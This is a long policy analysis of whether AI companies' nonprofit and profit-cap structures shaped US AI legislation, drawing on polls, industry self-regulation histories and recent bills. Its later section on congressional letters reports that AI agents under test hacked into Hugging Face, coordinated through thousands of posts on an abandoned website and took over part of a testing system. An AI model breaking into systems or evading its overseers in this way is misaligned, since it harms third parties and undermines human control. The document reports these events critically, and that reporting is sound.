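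In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of American voters, 62% preferred safety standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. Voters also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. These margins measure something different from the much smaller difference of about 3 points in the conjoint experiment. The poll asked about authority directly, while people in the experiment weighed it against two other features, one of which they cared about more.

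Americans are also wary when AI companies talk about regulation. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a 2026 poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% saw both motives equally. The remaining third said they didn't know enough to judge. Claims about a company's mission structure respond to this suspicion, and the undecided third is their most likely audience.

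It is uncertain whether winning people's trust would change their view of a law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) drew on a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023, when Altman and Amodei testified. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of regulation, which the survey measured by asking about policies such as slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI needs regulation. Both findings can be true, since trusting a company is much easier to reconcile with wanting some rules for it than with wanting its products banned. Neither result shows cause and effect. People who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust business.

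Researchers have come close to asking about ownership. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* asked 2,000 American adults which of six arrangements they would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI: their own government, another country's government, a private company, a joint venture between business and the state, a partnership of several nations, or no oversight at all. None of the options was a company governed by a charity or a trust.

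An experiment could fill this gap by describing the same AI company to two groups of officials, mentioning nonprofit control to only one group, and asking both about a licensing law. Finding enough officials would be difficult. If the true effect is the generous 3 points, and answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 40, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would take about 2,800 officials in each group, more than three times as many as in the two Stanford samples combined. Questioning the same officials before and after telling them about the structure would take fewer, but they could more easily guess the study's purpose.

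## What happened in earlier industries that regulated themselves

The officials in the Stanford experiments lost nothing if they misjudged a voluntary program. Researchers have also studied how legislators and regulators treated real companies, but those studies have a selection problem. Companies decide for themselves whether to cultivate a good name or join a voluntary program, rather than being assigned at random, so the ones that do may already have differed from the rest in ways that affect how officials treat them.

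### Who gets access to policymakers

The evidence closest to Altman's reception in the Senate is Werner (2015), *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, which Poliquin and Hou cited. Werner followed the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, over 11 years. He measured reputation by how engaged companies were perceived to be in socially responsible practices, and access by their testimony to Congress. Companies with better reputations got more access. How much reputation helped depended on the policymakers' party and on how politically active the company already was. Werner argues that policymakers use reputation as a shortcut for telling companies apart.

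British officials seem to behave similarly. Kollman and Favotto's *In Good Company?* counts the meetings that companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, had with ministry officials from 2010 to 2017, and their invitations to testify to parliamentary committees. Companies with higher environmental, social and governance ratings had better access, though the effect differed between ministries and Parliament. The governance part of such a rating usually covers matters like board independence, so a company's structure counted here, but only as part of its rating.

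Neither study can prove that reputation itself gained companies access. Werner had data on each company's finances and political activity, which helps because big companies that lobby heavily may get both good ratings and invitations. But a skilled public affairs office could still improve both. Causation may also run the other way. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, found that companies issued more press releases about social responsibility when their senator chaired a related committee. Huang argues that companies give the senator good local news to take credit for, hoping to avoid political trouble later.

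A bad reputation may matter more than a good one. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* found that officials avoided executives with objectionable views. *When A Political Sinner Does A Good Deed* (2026) suggests this is because officials worry about being associated with a disreputable firm.

OpenAI probably didn't need its charter to get a hearing in May 2023. *What CSR means to policymakers and how this effects firms’ political access*, in the Journal of Management Studies, says companies need to offer politicians something relevant and important to them to get access. OpenAI could do that as the maker of ChatGPT. IBM, an ordinary shareholder-owned company, testified at the same hearing.

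### Fewer inspections for volunteers

A good reputation could also lead a regulator to apply existing rules more leniently. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. They had to file a plan, but nobody could enforce the targets. The EPA said that companies would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention" for joining.

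Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tracked 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and found that manufacturers that volunteered to cut pollution faced considerably less regulatory scrutiny. The table gives the share of plants with at least one clean-air inspection or enforcement action in an average year, before statistical adjustment.

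| | Joined: 1989–91 | Joined: 1992–95 | Stayed out: 1989–91 | Stayed out: 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Enforcement rose less for the companies that joined, though the difference in these raw figures could be due to chance. After adjusting for earlier pollution, past violations, company size and local conditions, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. The reduction in inspections is in addition to the reduction plants received for polluting less.

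The companies that joined averaged about 34,000 employees, against 5,000 for those that stayed out. In 1989 and 1990 inspectors had visited their plants about 13 times per company, against fewer than three times for the others. Innes and Sam think the frequent inspections are partly why these companies joined, since they had the most to gain from gentler treatment. But a company that has just had unusually many inspections might get fewer later even if it does nothing. Innes and Sam tested for hidden differences that could explain both joining and the later drop, and found no sign of them. The tests depend on assumptions about how such differences would work, so some doubt remains.

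The inspectors may also have been right to look elsewhere. Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced companies' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. (They acknowledge that two other economists, Vidovic and Khanna, found no effect on pollution after allowing for the general trend.)

An AI company could win this kind of favor only from an official who already had rules to enforce. No US agency routinely inspected AI developers in 2023. The attorneys general who supervised OpenAI's charity were the nearest equivalent.

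### Responsible Care

Inspectors can safely relax only if the volunteers really do behave better than everyone else. In the chemical industry they apparently did not.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry had fallen from 30% towards 14%. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984. Nash surveyed such codes and found that they emerged in industries that people saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers for one company's failure.

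Every member of the association had to adopt the program's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, none of which set a level of emissions. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but King and Lenox observe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met that requirement by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

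King and Lenox studied toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what its size and line of business would predict. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began and improved more slowly afterward. From 1990, the yearly rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

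Selection is a serious problem here too, because large, well-known and dirty companies were the most likely to join. King and Lenox therefore also compared companies with themselves over time. On their measure of improvement relative to similar plants, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but this test relies on the few companies that joined late or left. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would have made them look worse. The program may also have pushed non-members to clean up by drawing public attention to them. For these reasons, King and Lenox are more confident that members did no better than non-members than they are that members did worse.

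Outsiders could easily confirm that a company had adopted Responsible Care, but they learned little about its conduct from this. The same is true of a mission structure. Companies with poor records also had the most to gain from the Responsible Care label, which is a reason to suspect their motives for adopting it. That suspicion fits OpenAI less well, since its founders chose the nonprofit form before they had any record to defend.

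King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which had a regulator's backing. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on outside pressure to discipline members, and that the more successful programs often have third parties check compliance.

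The chemical industry responded to the study in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In 2006, Congress still gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, many of which belonged to companies outside the industry's association.

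### Comic books, 1954

Comic book publishers fared better with Congress. In April and June 1954, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which later heard Altman, held hearings on whether crime and horror comics turned children into delinquents. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, the best-known critic of comics, wanted a law against selling the worst of them to children. No federal bill was close to passing, but cities and states had been passing their own restrictions for years.

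Publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America that September and adopted a code in October. The code banned vampires, ghouls and torture, and kept the words "horror" and "terror" out of titles. Reviewers working under Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, read comics before publication and gave a seal to those that passed. Many distributors refused to carry comics without the seal, so a publisher that ignored the code would lose many sales.

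In its 1955 report, the subcommittee rejected government censorship and looked to the industry to restrain itself. It warned that Congress would find other means if the new code failed, but Congress passed no law.

The failure of an earlier code strengthens the case that the 1954 code mattered. Some publishers had adopted the earlier code in 1948, but much of the industry stayed out, and it had largely collapsed by the time of the hearings. The 1954 code covered far more of the industry, although Dell, the biggest publisher, relied on its own standards and never joined.

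The Constitution may explain the lack of a federal law on comics as much as the industry's code does. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against magazines full of crime and bloodshed because it was too vague, so senators had reason to doubt that a federal law would survive. Some may never have intended to pass one. The code also did not satisfy every legislature. In 1955, New York restricted the sale of crime and horror comics to minors, and Britain, which has no First Amendment, banned horror comics for children.

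### Video games, 1994

Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl led a hearing on violent video games in December 1993. One of their examples was *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's heart. The two leading console makers already had their own policies. Nintendo had insisted on a version of the game without blood, while Sega allowed the blood and put age ratings on its games. Their executives attacked each other's approach in front of the senators, who wanted one system for the whole industry.

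Lieberman introduced a bill in February 1994 to create a federal commission that could impose ratings if the video game industry had not produced an adequate system within a year. The companies formed a trade association that spring and presented a plan to the senators in July. Their Entertainment Software Rating Board opened in September, with age ratings for games on every major console, and the bill never came to a vote.

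The link between the industry's offer and the lack of a law is unusually clear in this case, because the bill set out how companies could make legislation unnecessary. But Lieberman got most of what he wanted, because the voluntary ratings provided nearly everything the law would have added.

The bill might have failed even without the ratings. Lieberman's party lost its Senate majority that November. A federal ratings law would also have faced a court challenge, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors.

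Video game ratings took years to limit what children could buy. The Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers into shops to try to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over. The share who succeeded fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in the commission's 2011 report.

### Cigarettes, 1964

Congress legislated on cigarettes even though the manufacturers had an industry-wide code and a respected outsider to enforce it. The US Surgeon General reported in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Within months the manufacturers adopted an advertising code that restricted health claims and appeals to young people. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, administered the code and could fine a company up to $100,000.

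Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs in 1965 and, in a law signed in 1970, banned cigarette advertising from radio and television. The 1965 law was mild, however, and temporarily stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. Lobbying explains this leniency at least as well as the industry's code does. The code was weak because it dealt with how companies sold cigarettes and did not make the cigarettes any less dangerous.

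### When ownership was the reassurance

The codes for comics, games and cigarettes each covered most of an industry. They set rules for what companies published, sold or advertised, and had someone apply them to particular products. A mission structure, by contrast, concerns who runs one company. Nintendo in 1993 is a closer match because it was a single company that restrained itself more than its main rival. Its restraint visibly changed the product, but Lieberman and Kohl didn't treat it as a reason to leave the industry alone.

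Rupert Murdoch's purchase of *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981 is an even closer parallel to AI companies' mission structures. Murdoch already owned two of Britain's biggest-selling newspapers and needed the government's consent to buy more. He promised to protect the editors' independence and agreed that independent directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of an editor. John Biffen, the trade secretary, made these promises conditions of his consent and did not refer the purchase to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission.

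Biffen, the minister, wrote the company's internal structure into his decision, but he may have used the promises to defend a choice he would have made anyway. The previous owner had threatened to close both papers, and Murdoch's other papers supported Margaret Thatcher's government.

The safeguard was tested within about a year, when Murdoch asked Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, to resign in March 1982. The independent directors could have blocked a dismissal, but Evans resigned under pressure and later wrote that the guarantees had proved worthless. OpenAI's directors similarly found in 2023 that their power to dismiss Altman was hard to use. In 2022 the British government released Murdoch's company from the promises.

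American legislatures have relaxed rules for organizations partly because they were nonprofits. In the 1930s nonprofit plans, later called Blue Cross, began selling hospital insurance. New York passed a special law for them in 1934, and other states followed. These laws generally exempted the plans from holding the reserves required of commercial insurers, and often from taxes. The states had other reasons for relaxing the rules. Hospitals in a plan typically guaranteed care to its subscribers even if the plan ran short of money, which partly substituted for a reserve, and state officials supervised the plans. Congress withdrew the plans' federal tax exemption in 1986 because it had concluded that they now behaved much like commercial insurers.

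## What Congress and state legislatures did

New York's 1934 law on hospital plans wrote their nonprofit status into the statute. By contrast, none of the main American AI laws and bills up to December 2026 exempts developers that a charity controls, and no sponsor appears to have argued that a profit cap made a rule unnecessary. This is good evidence that AI companies' claims about their structure did not win them exemptions, since legislators have to write those down. It is much weaker evidence about whether the claims delayed legislation, because a committee can let a bill die without giving a reason.

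### After the 2023 hearing

Reporters noticed how well Altman's first hearing went. The Verge ran a headline, reproduced in TechYes' *Congress hates Big Tech*, that Congress "still seems optimistic about AI".

If OpenAI's structure had earned that goodwill, the goodwill should have faded once the structure was in doubt. By May 2025 OpenAI was about to abolish the profit caps, and Altman no longer wanted the licensing law he had proposed. Yet *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he "faced little in the way of pushback" from senators, and its headline called the reception friendly. The comparison is rough because the two hearings had different committees and subjects, but it suggests that Altman could get a warm welcome without the profit caps.

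Despite the warm welcome in 2023, the proposals that followed were strict. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published an outline for an AI law. It would require companies to get a license from an independent oversight body to develop high-risk AI, and would let people hold them liable for harm. It offered no easier route for nonprofits or public benefit corporations. According to Hendrix's transcript of a September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal went through the outline again and said that as a former attorney general he considered enforcement "absolutely key".

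Altman himself had suggested licensing. If he influenced the outline, he probably did so through that proposal, which the senators applied to his own company. The outline never became law.

The White House commitments of July 2023 are a clearer test, because companies with very different structures signed them on the same day. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Anthropic and Inflection, a smaller chatbot company, were public benefit corporations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were ordinary companies. All seven made the same promises, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognize AI-generated content. The Biden administration did not ask less of the companies with a public mission or give them anything extra.

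### California's first attempt

California came closest to a strict AI law in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

The bill's definition of a "person" who could be a developer included companies, partnerships, business trusts and "any other nongovernmental organization". A charity that trained a large enough model would therefore have had the same duties as Google.

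An early version of the bill, analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, let a developer avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" about a model, in effect concluding that it lacked dangerous capabilities. Each determination covered one model and did not depend on who owned the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed removing this exemption and adding outside audits.

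SB 1047 did address corporate structure, but as something a developer might abuse. The National Law Review explains that courts could have disregarded corporate formalities and held related companies jointly liable. The concern was that a developer would put its models in one company and its money in another. A legislator drafting a liability rule sees an unusual arrangement of subsidiaries more as a way around the law than as a reason for trust.

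OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that rules for the most advanced AI should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, where he had to give his reasons, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention who controlled the developers. A governor can leave out a reason, but it would be odd to leave out one that companies had been promoting to senators for more than a year.

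### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a milder law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

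In the findings at the start of the act, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety plans an industry practice. It also found that "not all developers" reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

The companies' voluntary plans did nearly the reverse of forestalling a law. They showed that such plans were practical, and the gaps in them became the argument for a law. This also matches the Stanford experiments, in which holdouts removed much of a voluntary program's effect on officials. The companies may still have gained something, because the law mostly requires what the leading ones already did, and a legislature starting from nothing might have asked for more.

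A developer counts as large under SB 53 if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts even when a nonprofit controls the company. For example, if a charity took in $200 million and a company it controls took in $400 million, their combined revenue of $600 million would make the developer large.

SB 53 might make claims about corporate structure riskier for developers. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It is unclear whether this covers claims about ownership. A developer's statement that a charity controls it probably would not be covered, but adding that this control ensures its models are safe would bring the statement closer to what the law covers.

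New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, came closer to favoring a type of institution. It exempted accredited colleges and universities, most of which are public or nonprofit, but only for academic research, and it would not have helped OpenAI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed up to similar European rules or agreed to testing with the federal government. If OpenAI had believed its nonprofit could win it lighter rules, it would have had good reason to mention the nonprofit in this letter. It relied instead on agreements with other regulators, which a state official could check much more easily.

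### The bill to stop OpenAI's conversion

Only one prominent bill addressed a mission structure. In early 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, which would have stopped a nonprofit set up to develop AI from converting into a for-profit company. The obvious target was OpenAI, which had just announced its restructuring plan.

AB 501 would have made part of what Altman described in his 2023 testimony a legal requirement, because OpenAI could no longer have ended the nonprofit's control on its own.

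In April 2025, Papan replaced the entire text of AB 501 with a measure about liens on aircraft. California legislators often reuse bills in this way, and amendments do not include an explanation. OpenAI had a strong interest in the result, but that is not evidence that it caused the change. The state's attorney general was already reviewing OpenAI's plans, so legislators could have thought a bill unnecessary.

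OpenAI was arguing at the time that its existing structure had to change, so whatever the reason for the bill's change, it was not that legislators felt reassured by having a nonprofit in charge. The episode does show how little claims about a company's structure committed anyone to. Nearly two years after senators heard that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, no legislature had made that control a legal requirement, and the one bill that would have done so had become a bill about aircraft.

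### The leading federal bills

The most developed federal proposal of 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It applies to any "entity" that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and it places more duties on larger developers.

A large developer is one that over three years has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes him. (The revenue tests do favor a laboratory that sells nothing, as OpenAI once did, but they favor a start-up with rich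 investors and no product just as much.)

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would need an annual independent audit. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend it, and developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

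The licensed verification organizations would examine a developer's "governance policies and practices" along with its safety plan. A well-designed trust or charity board could therefore count in a company's favor, but only after one of them had checked whether it worked. The company would still undergo the same examination as every other developer.

The bill also forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. Altman's remark that he had no equity relied on the same idea, that people judge better when they have no money at stake. The bill makes that idea an enforceable rule for auditors.

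| Measure | What decides whether it applies | Closest it comes to mission structure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Computing power and cost of training | Courts could look past corporate form |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Computing power and revenue | Counts affiliates' revenue together |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025) | As passed, computing power and cost | Exempts academic research at universities |
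| FRONTIER Act, US House (pending) | Computing power, revenue and spending | Outside verifiers assess governance |

Other federal bills go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals to ban superintelligence, to require a way to shut AI systems down, and to make developers liable when their agents hack into computers. The law firm mentions no provision in these proposals that depends on a developer's corporate form.

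In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of big AI companies, with the proceeds going to the public. The tax revives the idea behind the profit cap, but it would not require the companies' agreement.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that each company agreed to:

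1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Only the fourth concerns corporate structure, and any company can set up a board committee without changing who elects its directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the board from which Meta will draw its committee. The accord's terms are the same for Meta as for Anthropic, where a trust elects several directors.

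Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord is therefore the clearest case of an American government accepting voluntary restraint in place of law. The government accepted a set of audits and controls across nearly all the leading US developers, which is much closer to the industry-wide programs in the Stanford experiments than to one company's charity. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories even conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

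The accord has its own weaknesses. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, at least at first, its own method.

An executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement, a framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. This one was harder for outsiders to check, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained in September that the framework itself was confidential. Senators had also found OpenAI's profit caps hard to check in 2023.

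### Altman's retreat from licensing

Two years after he proposed a licensing agency, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* reported. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation would be enough, Altman replied, "No, I think some policy is good," but said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far".

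By June 2026, Sam Altman was lobbying against approval requirements. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked members of Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and more scientists to test models. The department would be able to evaluate a model but not block it.

Altman weakened his support for regulation over the same period in which OpenAI weakened its structure. This suggests that he was not offering the structure as a substitute for law, since he should then have become more willing to accept law as OpenAI removed the profit caps. A simpler explanation for both changes is that uncapped shares made it easier for OpenAI to raise money, and having no approval process made it easier to release products quickly.

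He gave different reasons, chiefly that American companies needed to move fast to stay ahead of China. His 2023 case for licensing rested on what later systems might do. Those systems had begun to arrive by 2026, so on his original reasoning the case had grown stronger, although a licensing agency could well be slow or clumsy. About seven weeks after his visit to Washington, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company.

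### Former insiders make the case for a law

OpenAI's structure was most useful in Washington to people who wanted regulation. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had thought the structure might let the company govern itself in the public interest. Their experience on the board persuaded them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start building effective regulation, but warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies.

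Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had joined the board, rejected Toner and McCauley's account in the same magazine within days. The law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal for the board and concluded that the previous directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

That reply bears on whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but it does much less to rebut the argument for a law. If Toner and McCauley are right, a board with good reason to remove a chief executive could not enforce its decision, and the structure failed under commercial pressure. If Taylor and Summers are right, directors with no financial stake nearly destroyed the company over something unrelated to safety, which does not support leaving safety to such directors. A defender of OpenAI could say that it fixed the problem by choosing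 better directors, but a legislator would still be relying on a private company to keep choosing them well.

Toner made her argument that September at Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate hearing for former insiders. She told the senators that companies say it is too early to regulate because the science is immature. She said this amounted to companies admitting that they don't know how to make their systems safe, then promising to be "extra, extra safe" while profit and competition drive their decisions. She asked for six measures, including transparency requirements, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

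William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions". He had worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems. He said that its leaders had left after struggling to get the resources they needed, and that the team no longer existed.

The senators sounded less trusting too. Blumenthal recalled that Altman had assured him in his office that there would be safeguards. He then said that social media companies had asked for trust for years and that "we've learned we can't". Hawley said that the executives who had testified always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He named no one, but he was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman say he had no equity.

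### Letters and investigations

Members of Congress also began asking OpenAI to account for its promises. In July 2024 Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices and asked whether the company would keep a commitment to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Trahan sent questions about safety and whistleblowers in August. Most of the questions were about conduct, which outsiders can check more easily than a board's intentions.

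OpenAI's origins as a charity became a reason to investigate it in May 2026, when James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about the possible misuse of nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which their executives had invested. Comer cited reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the fusion company Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous one. According to the reports, some employees avoided an internal discussion of the deal for fear that their messages would end up in court.

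Comer asked for a briefing from a company officer and for documents going back to 2015 on how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. His letter did not summon Altman to testify, although some reports said it did. He said the findings could lead to legislation on nonprofits and start-ups. Congress might also question an ordinary company whose chief executive had outside investments, but because OpenAI called itself a charity, legislators could also ask whether donations had been diverted.

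The Senate inquiries began after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, alarmed that the agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website to coordinate, and that OpenAI had reportedly given outside investigators data covering only one week. He accused the company of putting "performance and profit" ahead of public safety, and said this showed the need for the mandatory audits in his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

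Blumenthal's seventh question was about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board on critical safety decisions. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had ever rejected its recommendations. No senator had asked anything like this in 2023. It is a much better question than whether a nonprofit controls OpenAI, because the answer would show whether the people with authority over safety had used that authority.

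Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that Hawley had opened an investigation through a different subcommittee. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes parts of his letter, which deal only with conduct. He alleged that after agents had taken over part of the testing system, OpenAI's leaders restarted the tests in early July without understanding what the agents were doing.

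House members wrote to OpenAI about the breach, seeking its logs, public hearings and new federal rules (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient because it did not include the logs.

### Why there is still no federal law

On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. AI companies' claims about their mission structures are one possible reason Congress had not passed such legislation, but several other explanations have more evidence.

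The change of administration explains at most part of why Congress hasn't passed such a law. Trump revoked several of Biden's directives on AI in January 2025 (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025) and has resisted new safety rules since, but Congress also passed no such law in the twenty months between Altman's first hearing and Trump's return.

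Fear of losing to China is more directly linked to a particular decision. Newsday (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on government review of AI models because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. A draft had given the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed in June gave it up to 30, and participation was voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributed the delay to pushback from industry, including the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Officials weakened a proposed safeguard in this case, and neither explanation involves a company's corporate structure.

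Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*). Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Sanders, who said the industry had $300 million to spend on politics, said that Congress had failed to act "precisely because of the huge amounts of money".

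He may be partly right, but the timing doesn't fit his argument well, because Leading the Future began only in August 2025. The industry has also lost some big fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That November, Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, its first target, but Hochul signed the act a month later.

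Lobbying began earlier than election spending and takes subtler forms. For the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might shape regulation to serve their own interests.

| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
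| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

A claim about corporate structure would fit best under deference to status. A senator who sees an executive as an idealist running a charity may take that executive's advice more readily than a bank's. But fewer than half of the experts mentioned deference, and it covers much besides corporate structure, such as fame and technical brilliance. The study also records what experts believe about influence and does not measure its effect on any bill.

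Probably the strongest explanation for Congress's failure to pass an AI law is that it fails to pass most technology bills, including popular ones. At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal cited the Senate's 91 to 3 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made social media companies responsible for protecting children. The House never passed it, and it expired at the end of that Congress. The companies it would have regulated had no charity in charge and no profit caps, and few senators trusted them. If a bill with that much support can fail when the companies have no mission structure to reassure legislators, an AI bill with less support could easily fail without one too.

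This comparison doesn't rule out a small effect. Measuring one would require a second Congress that faced the same technology and lobbying, but with OpenAI an ordinary company from the start. No such Congress exists, and the states are the nearest substitute. California and New York passed laws even though OpenAI and Anthropic had the same structures when dealing with them as with Congress, so the structures cannot have been enough to prevent legislation. Nobody can say whether those laws would have been stricter without the structures.

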